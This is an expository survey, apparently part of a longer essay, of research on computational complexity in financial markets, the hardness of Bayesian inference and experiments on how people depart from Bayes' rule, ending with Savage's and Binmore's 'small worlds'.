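The market maker could have predicted the asset's value by using one more variable, but prices may be hard to predict even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. In *Towards Understanding the Predictability of Stock Markets*, Aspnes, Fischer and colleagues (2010) study a market in which each trader follows one of a known set of strategies for buying, holding or selling based on past prices. In one version of the model, the price rises by a fixed amount if buyers outnumber sellers and falls by the same amount if sellers outnumber buyers. The forecaster knows the strategies but not how many traders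 use each.

Suppose there are two strategies, A and B. On Monday, A's followers buy, B's sell, and the price rises, so a forecaster can infer that A has more followers. If A's followers sell on Tuesday and B's buy, the price will fall. With more strategies, each day's price movement rules out some of the possible numbers of followers, and the chance of a rise tomorrow depends on the possibilities that remain. Aspnes and colleagues prove that if many traders use a small, fixed set of strategies, a forecaster can estimate this chance as closely as they like in polynomial time. The numbers of followers are then close to normally distributed, and fast methods exist for calculating with normal distributions.

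Forecasting is much harder if there are about as many strategies as traders. Aspnes and colleagues show how to build a price history that encodes a logical circuit, with the strategies as its variables and each day's price movement as a constraint on them. Even deciding whether the chance of a rise is above 2/3 or below 1/3 is then NP-hard. This holds even if every trader ignores prices and buys and sells on a fixed schedule.

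The number of strategies plays much the same role here as treewidth does in a Bayesian network. If most traders copy a few popular strategies, the market has a simple structure that a forecaster can use. Aspnes and colleagues suggest that a real stock's price might be largely determined by its past and still look random to every polynomial-time forecaster, but they don't claim to have shown this for any stock. In their simulations, twenty traders switched between following the trend and betting against it. When the traders looked at the last two days' price changes, about a quarter of the price charts looked strikingly like those of technology stocks. The resemblance was judged by eye, but it suggests that realistic-looking prices can come from a market with few strategies, the kind that is easy to forecast.

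### Efficient for whom?

Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect all available information, so that nobody can profit by analysing that information. In Bhattacharya's example, a trader who uses regulation and supply can make a profit only by also using growth. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines efficiency relative to a trader's resources. A market is efficient with respect to a given amount of time or memory if no strategy using that amount can make a profit.

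They work this out for memory. A memory-m strategy sees only the last m returns, where a return is the change in price from one day to the next. For every m, they construct a market that is efficient for traders with memory m but not for those with memory m + 1. With m = 2, for example, three returns in a row are each randomly +1 or −1, and the fourth is their product, which is another case of parity. A trader who remembers three returns can predict every fourth one, while a trader who remembers two does no better than chance.

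Traders also change the market they trade in. In Hasanhodzic and colleagues' model, a correct forecast pushes the return one unit towards zero, because the trader is using up the opportunity, and a wrong forecast pushes it one unit further away. They start with a repeating pattern of seven returns and a trader with memory 2:

| | Returns |
|---|---|
| At the start | −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, 3 |
| After one round | −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 4 |
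| After two rounds | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 |

(Hasanhodzic and colleagues' text gives 3 for the last return after one round, but their rule gives 4, which also fits the final value of 5.) After seeing −2 and then 2, the trader bets on a fall, which is right two times out of three. The third time, the price rises and the wrong bet makes it rise further. They call the result a bubble, and it doesn't form if the trader has memory 3.

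A trader with limited memory can also create opportunities for others. In one constructed market, a trader with more memory can gain 2 units per cycle. If a trader with less memory goes first, that gain rises to 4. Two parts of the cycle look the same to the trader with more memory but lead to opposite returns. The other trader's bets slightly change a return in just one of these parts, so the trader with more memory can tell them apart.

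This definition of efficiency makes Corollary 2 less surprising. Bhattacharya's market is efficient only for traders who drop growth. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly treats market structure as relative to the observer, since fully observed data can contain structure that an observer lacks the computing power to extract.

### Are markets efficient only if P equals NP?

Maymin (2009) makes a much stronger claim in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*. He asks whether an investor can quickly find out if any trading strategy based on past prices would have made a significant profit. Each strategy uses the last t price movements, each up or down, to decide whether to buy or stay out of the market. With t = 5 there are 32 possible patterns, which gives about 4.3 billion strategies.

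Maymin concedes that for a single asset, the search is easy despite this number. For each pattern, the investor adds up the returns that followed it in the past, and buys after that pattern if the total is positive. To make the search hard, Maymin adds several assets and a limited budget. Choosing which opportunities to pay for is then the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Finding that set is NP-hard in general. Maymin also assumes that investors look further back as their data grow. He concludes that if P differs from NP, the search will eventually require more computation than all the computers in the market can provide, and profitable patterns will remain.

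For the converse, Maymin tries to make an efficient market solve 3-SAT. Each variable becomes a share, and each clause becomes an order that the market can fill in any of three ways. "A or B or not C" becomes "buy A, buy B or sell C", where filling one part cancels the other two. Maymin argues that if there is a way to fill all the orders at a guaranteed profit, an efficient market will fill them and so solve the formula.

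There are several problems with this argument:

- The budget makes it hard to choose the best set of opportunities, but each opportunity is still easy to find. Other investors with money to spare could trade on it until it disappeared.
- Knapsack problems are often easy in practice. A standard method takes a number of steps proportional to the number of items times the budget, so a thousand items and a budget of a million dollars, counted in whole dollars, take about a second at a billion steps per second.
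- Looking further back as the data grow soon leaves nothing to learn from. An investor with 1,000 days of prices who looks at 50-day patterns has 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁵, and only 950 examples. Almost none will appear twice.
- The three-way orders didn't exist when Maymin wrote, as he acknowledges. Nothing in them stops the market from buying A to fill one order and selling A to fill another, although A can't be both true and false.

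Maymin answers a different objection, that approximate methods may work well even if P differs from NP. He replies that ruling out 99% of strategies isn't enough, because investors would pay a great deal to find the profitable ones among the rest. That is fair, but it assumes those strategies are hard to find, which his argument doesn't establish.

Maymin's evidence comes from momentum trading, which means buying shares that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman had found that the strategy lost 6.56% in 1927–1940, gained 3.65% in 1941–1965 and gained 5.10% in 1965–1989. The main database of share prices grew from 125,000 entries to 1.75 million between 1940 and 1989. Maymin predicted that more data would bring more unexploited patterns, but the three periods differed in many other ways, so they are very weak support. In *The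 computational hardness of pricing compound options*, Braverman and Pasricha call his result a conjecture, which seems more accurate than calling it a theorem.

Weinberger (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from computational hardness in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*. He proves that processing the orders in large brokers' smart routing systems is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. Data with structure this complex can look random to a participant with too little computing power, who then can't profit from it. Weinberger concludes that markets are normally efficient relative to the computing power of their participants. He and Maymin disagree largely about the definition of efficiency, since Maymin calls a market inefficient if it contains patterns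 that nobody can find, while Weinberger calls such a market efficient.

A companion paper, *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (Maymin, 2026), applies the idea to firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Each firm sees its rivals' prices but not the state of demand, so it may be unable to tell whether a rival has broken the agreement or adjusted to demand as agreed. Maymin proves that detecting cheating is NP-hard in general and argues that the agreement then collapses. But his theorem also assumes that no fast method does noticeably better than chance on the cases that actually arise, which is a stronger condition than P ≠ NP. He also shows that firms can sustain a partial agreement if they detect cheating somewhat more reliably than chance. He cites a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose by 9% after they adopted pricing algorithms, so the difficulty of detecting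 cheating may offer consumers little protection.

### Contracts that are hard to value

The designer of a financial contract may profit from making the contract hard to interpret, just as a firm may profit from writing a report that is hard to interpret. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge showed how in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, first circulated in 2009.

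Some derivatives pool many assets, such as mortgages. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans and knows that 50 of them are lemons, or bad loans. It creates 1,000 derivatives, each backed by a pool of 100 loans, with every loan in 100 pools. A derivative fails if its pool contains more than ten lemons. If the bank fills the pools at random, the average pool contains five lemons and fewer than 1% of the derivatives fail. But the bank could put eleven lemons in each of 100 pools, so that at least 10% of the derivatives fail, then sell those and keep the safer ones.

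Buyers can see which loans are in which pools, but not which loans are lemons. To detect the tampering, they would have to find a group of loans that appears unusually often in the same group of pools. As Braverman and Pasricha explain, Arora and colleagues model this as finding a dense subgraph, a part of a network with unusually many links. Nobody knows a fast general method for this, and Arora and colleagues' result assumes there is none, even when the rest of the network is random. Under that assumption, derivatives can worsen the disadvantage of uninformed buyers, which economists usually expect them to reduce.

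David Zuckerman later found that if sellers have to fill the pools according to a fixed mathematical design, they can't concentrate the lemons enough to do much harm. Buyers then only have to check that the seller followed the design.

Braverman and Pasricha show that a contract can be hard to value even if nobody hides anything. An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a set price, and a compound option is an option on another option. Suppose a basic contract pays $1 or nothing, depending on 100 coin tosses. On top of it is a chain of 100 options, each of which gives the right to buy two units of the contract below for 50 cents each. The holder decides at each level before seeing the next toss:

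1. If the contract below will be worth $1 whichever way the next toss falls, two units bought for 50 cents each bring a profit of $1.
2. If it will be worth $1 after one result and nothing after the other, its expected value is 50 cents, so the right to buy it at that price is worthless.

The top option is therefore worth $1 if the basic contract pays for every sequence of tosses, and nothing if it fails to pay for even one. A single sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

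Many of the earlier hardness results depended on events so improbable that a bounded agent would lose almost nothing by ignoring them. In option pricing, such an event can change the price from $1 to nothing. Braverman and Pasricha prove that pricing chains of options to sell is PSPACE-hard. For chains with fewer layers, they consider a buyer who can learn about the basic asset only by looking up its value in one future state at a time. To price an option to within about a thousandth, this buyer needs on the order of 10¹⁸ look-ups for three layers and 10²⁴ for four, which would take about 32 years and 32 million years at a billion look-ups per second. Braverman and Pasricha leave open whether pricing would become easy if a contract's largest possible gain or loss were limited.

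### Learning from neighbours

Outside markets, people also learn from what others say or do, but those others' opinions may have a common source. Suppose ten friends all recommend an asset to an investor. Each friend has listened to two analysts, a famous one whom all ten follow and another whom none of the others follow. An analyst receives good news with probability 40% if the asset is good and 30% if it is bad. A friend recommends the asset if at least one of their analysts has good news, which is the right response to that evidence.

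If the asset is equally likely to be good or bad, an investor who treats the ten recommendations as independent will be 91% confident that it is good. The correct figure is 57%, because the famous analyst's good news alone would account for all ten. In Leung's theory, this error, called correlation neglect, results from limited memory. The correct calculation is easy here because the network is simple.

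Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, show that Bayesian inference from friends' recommendations is intractable in general. They use the same signal probabilities, but any two friends may have an analyst in common. If all the friends recommend the asset, at least one of each friend's two analysts must have had good news. The analysts with good news therefore form a vertex cover, a set that includes at least one analyst from every pair. To interpret the recommendations, the investor has to know the size of the smallest vertex cover, because that is the fewest analysts who could have had good news. Finding this size is NP-hard, even approximately.

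Hązła and colleagues add one more person, who has strong evidence against the asset. With this evidence, the investor should be almost certain that the asset is bad if there is a small vertex cover, and almost certain that it is good if there isn't. So it is NP-hard to work out which of these two beliefs the investor should hold, and an approximate posterior is no easier to compute than an exact one. The problem arises after only two rounds of communication. The obvious method is an exhaustive search, which lists every combination of private signals and crosses out those that don't fit what people said.

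Some networks avoid this difficulty:

- In a transitive network, every neighbour of a neighbour is also a neighbour, so nobody's opinion reflects sources that the learner can't observe directly. Complete networks, in which everyone observes everyone else, are a special case.
- Fast methods also exist for some networks shaped like trees.
- If signals and beliefs follow a joint normal distribution, learners can update with linear algebra.
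- If people pass on their original evidence with its source attached, instead of just their conclusions, nobody has to work out what overlaps.

An exchange where everyone sees every trade is closer to a complete network than a group of friends is, so public trading may make it easier to learn from others. Traders can still misread the orders they see, though.

These are worst-case results, like Cooper's. Hązła and colleagues built the networks to be hard, and the combinations of signals that cause trouble in them are exponentially unlikely. They leave open whether some fast method would work for all networks with high probability. Scott Aaronson had earlier shown that two people can approximate Bayesian updating efficiently on average if they add noise to the opinions they exchange. Hązła and colleagues show that noise doesn't remove the worst-case hardness in larger networks. Their model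 also assumes that everyone knows the whole network, which people rarely do. An investor who doesn't know which analysts their friends follow must also account for uncertainty about the network, which probably makes the problem harder.

### Laboratory markets with hard valuation problems

Experimenters can give people a hard valuation problem and see whether the market solves it. Peter Bossaerts and several co-authors use the knapsack problem. According to the University of Melbourne's *Asset pricing and computational complexity*, it represents valuing a firm as a set of projects, where the firm has to choose which ones to carry out.

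A typical market has a share for each item, which pays a fixed amount, such as $1, if the item belongs to the best solution and nothing if it doesn't. Everyone sees the same weights and values, so nobody has private information except what they have worked out. Suppose the weight limit is 10 and the items are:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight | What its share pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
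| A | 6 | 10 | 1.67 | $0 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 1.60 | $1 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 1.60 | $1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | $0 |

A natural shortcut is to take the items with the highest value per unit of weight that still fit. This selects A and D, worth 15 in total, while the best solution is B and C, worth 16. A trader who uses the shortcut gets 94% of the best value but is wrong about every share. An approximation good enough for packing a bag is therefore useless for pricing these shares, and someone who knows the solution can make a riskless profit at the other traders' expense. In *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity*, Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2018) identify a tension between standard asset pricing, which requires that no such profits remain in the market, and individual traders' reliance on procedures they can practically carry out.

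A person who checked one combination per second would need about 17 minutes to search ten items exhaustively, so even a small problem is rich for a participant with five minutes. Asking many people doesn't necessarily help. Traders in an ordinary forecasting market may each have an independent clue about an uncertain event, so their errors tend to cancel out, but traders in a knapsack market who use the same shortcut all make the same mistake.

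In *Executing Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Meloso, Bossaerts and Copic (2006) compared prizes and markets as ways of rewarding people for solving knapsack problems, and found that both worked equally well. Participants in the markets traded a lot, and prices were informative but noisy. Meloso and colleagues conclude that Bayesian theory can't explain these results. If traders were ideal Bayesians, they would all know the solution from the start and have nothing to disagree about. If prices revealed the solution as soon as one trader found it, nobody would gain much from solving the problem, so the noise in prices may be what makes the effort worthwhile.

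This failure is milder than the one in Bhattacharya's example, since the prices did carry some information. Market design also seems to matter. The University of Melbourne researchers report several designs that significantly improve problem solving. Using a separate share for every item tends to make prices noisy and spread the solution poorly, whereas using a single well-chosen security for each problem can make prices accurate and help more people learn the answer.

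Hard problems may even help a market reach equilibrium. If two people with the same tastes and budget both want the only copy of an item, there may be no price at which exactly one of them buys it. Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, in *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, propose that prices can settle where the best purchase is hard to work out. People with identical preferences then put in different amounts of effort and choose different things, which can match demand to supply. Ideal Bayesians would all solve the problem correctly, so the market might have no equilibrium. Their experiments measure how groups of traders perform. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, study how individuals handle knapsack problems.

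## Do people depart further from Bayes as problems get harder?

Someone solving a knapsack problem can see every item's weight and value, so they have no uncertainty about the facts. But an ideal Bayesian is certain of every logical truth, including which set of items is best, so anyone who fails to find that set falls short of the ideal. Murawski and Bossaerts measured how often this happens. They gave 20 participants eight knapsack problems and two attempts at each, with up to four minutes per attempt. Participants clicked items in and out of the knapsack while the screen showed the total weight and value, and they earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

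Participants found the best set of items in 37% of attempts, while random search would have found it in about 10%. Their success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. Yet the average set they submitted had 97.4% of the best set's value, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. Their sets came closer to the maximum value on the problems that fewer people solved, perhaps because a problem is harder to solve when many sets are nearly as good as the best.

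People did worse on problems that were harder by some of the measures computer scientists use. Success fell as the number of items rose, and also as Sahni-k rose. Sahni-k is the number of items one has to choose by exhaustive search before a simple shortcut can correctly fill the rest of the knapsack. The shortcut is the one from the last section, which takes items by value per unit of weight and so picked A and D instead of B and C. In that example k is 1, because once the solver puts B in, A no longer fits and the shortcut adds C. In an earlier experiment with 124 participants, success also fell as k rose.

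Participants' success didn't depend on the size of the table that a computer would fill in to solve the problem by the standard method. For one problem, this table would take about 109 bits of working memory, far more than a person has. Participants seem instead to have started with the shortcut and then swapped items to improve the result. They rarely removed a wrong item they had put in early.

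Of the participants who solved a problem on their first attempt, 31% failed to solve it on the second, so many probably didn't know that they had found the best set. Adding up a set's value is easy, but knowing that no other set is better requires ruling out all the others. This may also explain why participants kept searching long after the average gain had dropped to zero, since someone who can't tell whether they have found the best set has some reason to keep looking. Murawski and Bossaerts instead see the continued search as a violation of the economic principle that people stop when further effort no longer pays.

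### Why problems in the middle are hardest

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* points out that whether computational complexity affects people's decisions is an empirical question, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested for such an effect on three kinds of yes-or-no problem. Twenty-four people decided whether 3-SAT formulas had a solution, and another 23 decided whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given limit. Franco and colleagues compared the results with those of their 2021 experiment, in which participants decided whether a knapsack of six items could reach a target value.

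They kept the size of the problems fixed within each task and varied how constrained they were. Every 3-SAT formula had five variables, which allow 32 assignments of true and false. A random clause of three variables rules out one assignment in eight, so a formula with m clauses has 32 × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average:

| | Clauses | Average number of solutions | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosely constrained | 10 | 8.4 | yes |
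| In between | 24 | 1.3 | yes or no, about equally often |
| Tightly constrained | 35 | 0.3 | no |

Loosely constrained formulas are easy because they have many solutions, and almost any search soon finds one. Tightly constrained formulas tend to be easy because contradictions appear after the solver has set only a few variables, which rules out many assignments at once. In between, there are few solutions or none, and a wrong start can avoid contradiction until nearly every variable has a value. Computer scientists call the average difficulty of random problems at a given level of constraint typical-case complexity. For 3-SAT with many variables, the hardest random formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable. In Franco and colleagues' small formulas, half had a solution at 4.8 clauses per variable.

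People also found the problems in between hardest. The odds of a correct answer were about eight times lower there than for the other problems in the route task, five times lower in 3-SAT and four times lower in the knapsack task. Someone who was right 95% of the time on the easier route problems would be right about 70% of the time on the harder ones. Participants made more mistakes on the harder problems even though they spent more time on them, about 16 seconds more in 3-SAT and 5 in the route task.

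A second measure, instance complexity, applies to individual problems. For the knapsack, it is the gap between the target and the best possible value, divided by the total value of all the items. The four items in the earlier example are worth 31 in total, and the best set is worth 16. A target of 8 has an instance complexity of 8/31, and most people would quickly see that they can reach it. Targets of 16 and 17 have instance complexities of 0 and 1/31 and are much harder to judge. This measure explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between route problems, 47% between knapsack problems and 17% between 3-SAT formulas.

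These results could partly reflect slips in arithmetic. If the target is 17 and the best set is worth 16, an error of one in adding the values can produce a wrong answer, however well the person has searched. But a similar pattern appeared in 3-SAT, which requires no arithmetic.

All of these problems are small for a computer. It can test 32 assignments or 64 sets of items in well under a microsecond. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips through 20 cities, but a standard method finds the shortest in less than half a second at a billion steps per second. But a person with 110 seconds would have to check seven clauses per second to test all 32 assignments against all 24 clauses. The experiments therefore test what people can do with limited time and attention. The theorems in the earlier sections, including Cooper's, concern how running time grows with problem size, so an experiment with five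 variables can't confirm or refute them.

Typical-case complexity is relevant to how often an agent will meet a hard case, which the theorems leave open. Among random problems, the hard ones are concentrated in a narrow range between too few constraints and too many. Franco and colleagues do not settle whether the problems people face in real life follow the same pattern.

### More possible states

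Experiments on belief updating can vary the number of possible states. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, recruited 3,856 people online for a version of the bag experiments described earlier. Each participant faced 2, 3, 4, 5 or 11 bags, knew how many red and blue balls each contained, and saw one ball drawn from a bag chosen at random. They reported how likely it was that the ball came from each bag. One answer, chosen at random, earned $10 if it was within 3% of the exact posterior.

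With two bags, people underreacted on average, as they did in most experiments in the meta-analysis that Zhu and colleagues fitted. With three bags, a majority overreacted. Both the share of people who overreacted and the size of the overreaction kept rising up to 11 bags. A rule that always underweights the evidence, like the one Zhu and colleagues derived, can't produce this reversal.

Ba and colleagues measure the reaction by how far a person's beliefs move the expected share of red balls, relative to how far Bayes' rule would move it. Suppose the bags are equally likely and their shares of red balls are evenly spaced from 30% to 70%. Before the draw, the expected share is 50%. After a red ball, the correct increase depends on the number of bags:

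| Bags | Shares of red balls | Correct increase in expected share | Someone who always adds 5.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30%, 70% | 8 points | reacts 30% too little |
| 3 | 30%, 50%, 70% | 5.3 points | reacts 5% too much |
| 5 | 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 4 points | reacts 40% too much |

The last column describes a hypothetical person who responds the same way however many bags there are. This person would underreact with two bags and overreact with three or more, as the participants did. So people could produce this pattern without computing less accurately as the number of bags grows. They might just fail to notice that a red ball is weaker evidence about the contents of the bag when there are more bags in the middle of the range.

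Ba and colleagues explain the pattern in two stages. First, because their attention is limited, people focus on the bag that best fits the ball they saw. After a red ball, that is the bag with the most red balls. This focus makes them overreact, especially when the other bags have more of the prior probability. They then process the evidence imprecisely, which pulls their answers back towards equal probabilities for every bag. The imprecision has the larger effect when there are two bags, but the narrow focus outweighs it when there are more.

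Ba and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment that favours attention over the length of the calculation as an explanation for departures from Bayes. The ten possible states were bags of only two kinds, and people underreacted significantly. Ba and colleagues suggest that people group identical bags together, so that ten bags of two kinds are no harder to picture than two bags.

The direction of the error also depends on what draws people's attention. In a follow-up, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (2025), Ba and colleagues removed the cues that make one state stand out. People then underreacted in both simple and complex environments, and more in the complex ones. In both studies, people departed further from Bayes' rule as complexity increased, but in opposite directions.

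Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, offer a more general account. In their model, people start from how strong evidence has usually been in their experience and adjust only partly to the features of the current problem. Someone who ignores a single feature will overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, but someone who ignores several may overreact to both.

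### Counting the same evidence twice

In the bag experiments, it is hard to tell whether people misunderstand the problem or make mistakes in solving it. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. Participants had five minutes to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each made an independent estimate. In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75.

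One group saw these four numbers. The other group saw A's estimate, 12, and three reports that each averaged A's estimate with one of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone can recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12. But a person who averages the four messages counts A's estimate too many times and gets 9.88.

Enke and Zimmermann scored answers on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 means treating the messages as independent. Most people in the second group were close to one end or the other. The group earned about €2.70 less than the first group, almost half of a participant's average earnings from the task. The experimenters then varied the problem, with 46 or 47 people facing each version. These are the median scores that Enke and Zimmermann report:

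| Version with overlapping messages | Computers | Messages | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Triple stakes | 4 | 4 | 0.65 |
| Participants choose when to start | 4 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Small problem | 2 | 2 | 0.00 |
| Small problem with extra messages | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |

The bias disappeared in the small problem, but people could get the right answer there by copying one of the two messages, which was already the average of both computers' estimates. The version with extra messages is more informative. It added two messages that contained nothing new. People could still copy the same number, so the arithmetic was no harder, but neglect rose by about 0.34 on average.

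Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the problem but didn't improve their answers. If they had been avoiding a tedious calculation, a higher reward should have persuaded more of them to do it. Drawing attention to the overlap did improve their answers. When participants alternated between independent and overlapping messages, and had to notice which kind they were getting, average neglect fell by 0.25, or nearly half. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had a similar effect.

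Most of these errors therefore seem to come from how people approached the problem. Everyone had passed a test on how the computers produced the messages, and the calculation takes a few doublings, subtractions and an average. For someone with five minutes, the environment is sparse. Many participants didn't think of working back to the original estimates, much like the banker in the earlier example, who needed a colleague's hint.

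The size of the effect is less certain than its cause. The version that let people choose when to start used the same problem as the original, yet its median was only 0.24, about the same as for the small problem with extra messages. Comparisons between groups of this size therefore need some caution.

Leung's prediction that people neglect correlation more in complex problems fits these results. His explanation fits less well, because it relies on limited memory, and a hint doesn't give people more memory. A hint might still help them use the memory they have.

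### Finding a model in data

Enke and Zimmermann told participants how the messages were generated, but Bhattacharya's trader has to work out from past data which variables matter. Several recent experiments give people a similar task.

In *Extracting Models From Data Sets* (Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024), participants did fairly well at finding patterns in data. Given a set of observations and almost no information about where it came from, they identified the correct pattern of correlations 61% of the time. They got the pattern wrong in 13% of cases, most often when the data contained a confounding variable, which affects two others and so makes them move together even if neither influences the other.

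In the 2025 version of the paper, Fréchette and colleagues emphasise that participants who saw identical data consistently disagreed about which variables predicted the outcome. Some ignored relevant variables, and others used irrelevant ones. This matters for Bhattacharya's argument because if people ignore different variables, a market as a whole may miss less than any one trader does.

In *On the complexity of forming mental models* (Kendall and Oprea, 2024), participants had to predict what would come next in data generated by simple rules. They often failed to find a rule that worked. Those who succeeded often couldn't describe their rule, so asking people to explain their model would understate what they have learned. When several rules fitted the data, people tended to choose the same simple ones.

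A person may also know that two models are possible and act as if there were only one. *Model Uncertainty* (Musolff and Zimmermann, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants estimated a company's value without knowing which of two models gave the true figure. If one model gives 100 and the other 200, and both are equally likely, the expected value is 150. When the models were complex, participants completely ignored their uncertainty about which was right. An ideal Bayesian considers both models until the evidence rules one out, so someone who commits to one at the start can go wrong even if they apply it perfectly.

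### Spreading a limited number of samples

People can also do well when the number of possibilities grows. In the apricot experiment, participants divided a budget of coins among suppliers and saw the results only after spending every coin. Since the suppliers looked alike beforehand, there were only two ways to divide two coins (both on one supplier, or one on each of two), but 42 ways to divide ten and 8,349 ways to divide 32. If people had to compare all of these, their choices should have been much worse with large budgets.

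Vidal and colleagues tested 126 people, with budgets of up to 10 coins in some versions and up to 32 in others. They summarised each person's strategy by how quickly the number of suppliers rose with the budget, and compared it with the best possible strategy. Their estimates imply these increases in the number of suppliers when the budget doubles:

| Average share of good apricots | Best strategy | Participants |
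|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 74% |
| 50% | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 53% | 61% |

Participants came close to the best strategy, and their deviations had little effect on how many good apricots they got. They tended to sample too few suppliers when they had few coins and too many when they had a lot, so their errors didn't simply grow with the budget. One reason they coped with thousands of options may be that a simple rule works well here. The number of suppliers to sample is roughly a fixed power of the number of coins, which a person can approximate without comparing the options or knowing the formula.

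The remaining errors look like the partial adjustment in Bastianello and Imas's model. Participants changed their strategies only about 40% as much as the best strategy changes between the environment with the fewest good apricots and the one with the most. They got closer to the best strategy with practice in both environments. But people who had just left the environment with the fewest good apricots sampled too many suppliers in the next one, and those who had just left the one with the most sampled too few.

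## When is the ideal Bayesian model still worth using?

In the apricot experiment, people came close to the best strategy, though few of them could have calculated it. The ideal model predicted their behaviour fairly well, and the researchers could also measure errors against it. A theorist can treat the ideal Bayesian as a description of what agents do, a target for them to approximate, or a standard for judging them. A rich environment creates different problems for each of these uses.

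### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for the Bayesian model in economics, himself limited its scope. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) contrasts two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". An agent who took the first literally would have to choose now a detailed plan for their whole life that covers every possible state of the world. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do it, and adds that we can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

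An agent has to define a small world, a problem simple enough that it can work out what each act would lead to in every possible state before choosing. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. There are two states, since the sixth egg is either good or rotten, or four if the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. Savage had no general rule for choosing a small world and thought it was a matter of judgment and experience.

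In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that modern Bayesians have forgotten this restriction. Savage's axioms require only that an agent's choices be consistent, and don't specify where its probabilities come from. On Binmore's reading, the agent starts with gut feelings about what it would believe after each possible course of events, then adjusts them until they are consistent. For example, an investor might be 50% confident in a firm now, and expect to be 70% confident after good earnings and 60% after bad ones. If good and bad earnings are equally likely, these figures are inconsistent, because the investor's current confidence should equal the average of the two later figures. Changing the later figures to 65% and 35% would remove the inconsistency.

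Once all the imagined posteriors are consistent with each other, the agent can derive them from a single prior, and Bayes' rule is only a way to avoid remembering them all. The prior therefore comes last in this account, whereas most Bayesian models start with it.

This adjustment takes a lot of work. With ten pieces of news, each of which may be good, bad or still to come, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations to consider. At one second each, that would take about 16 hours. With thirty pieces of news, it would take 6.5 million years. An agent that can't finish may meet what Binmore, following Nassim Taleb, calls a black swan, an event whose implications it hadn't explored. His example is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. He argues that after such an event it can be rational to think again and reach conclusions that Bayes' rule wouldn't have given.

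### When the two limits come apart

Savage's limit, as Binmore reads it, concerns whether an agent can list the relevant states and settle on their probabilities. Bhattacharya's distinction between rich and sparse environments concerns whether it has time to calculate with them. (Leung's use of "small world" and "big world" concerns memory instead.)

Chess shows the difference between not knowing the possibilities and being unable to compute over them. The rules determine every legal position, and Binmore counts any game as a small world "almost by definition". Yet Savage names chess as a case where nobody can plan for every contingency in advance, so his restriction of the theory to small worlds seems to have been partly about computation. Cooper's networks are a clearer example, because an agent may know all 4,900 numbers that describe such a network and still have no feasible way to compute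 a posterior.

Conversely, an environment can be sparse even though the world is large in Binmore's sense. An investor who describes a bank with three yes-or-no variables has only eight states to consider and can update with pencil and paper. If the bank then fails because of a kind of security the investor had never heard of, a faster computer would not have helped.

These problems need different remedies. An agent in a rich environment needs more time, a simpler network or a good approximation. For an agent surprised by a black swan, Binmore proposes replacing each single probability with a lower and an upper probability. Suppose an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the agent knows only that the probability of drawing white is between 0 and 2/3. Binmore would assess a bet on white using an average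 of these two limits.

### Does the ideal describe what people do?

The ideal Bayesian model doesn't literally describe how an agent thinks in a rich environment unless the agent has found some structure that makes updating easy. The model can also fail in a sparse environment. Many people avoid betting on black or white in the urn example, and their choices often fit no single set of probabilities. Binmore reports that he and his colleagues found very little of this aversion in an experiment with a small-world setting. Reducing participants' suspicion that the experimenter could rig the draw seems to be what matters. But the Bayesian model performed reasonably well only for people who also passed some test of rationality, such as giving the same answer to a question worded in two ways.

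Economists often reply that they never meant the model literally. *Rationality of Belief* explains that modern economics counts an agent as rational if it satisfies Savage's axioms and behaves as if it had a prior, whether or not it does the calculation.

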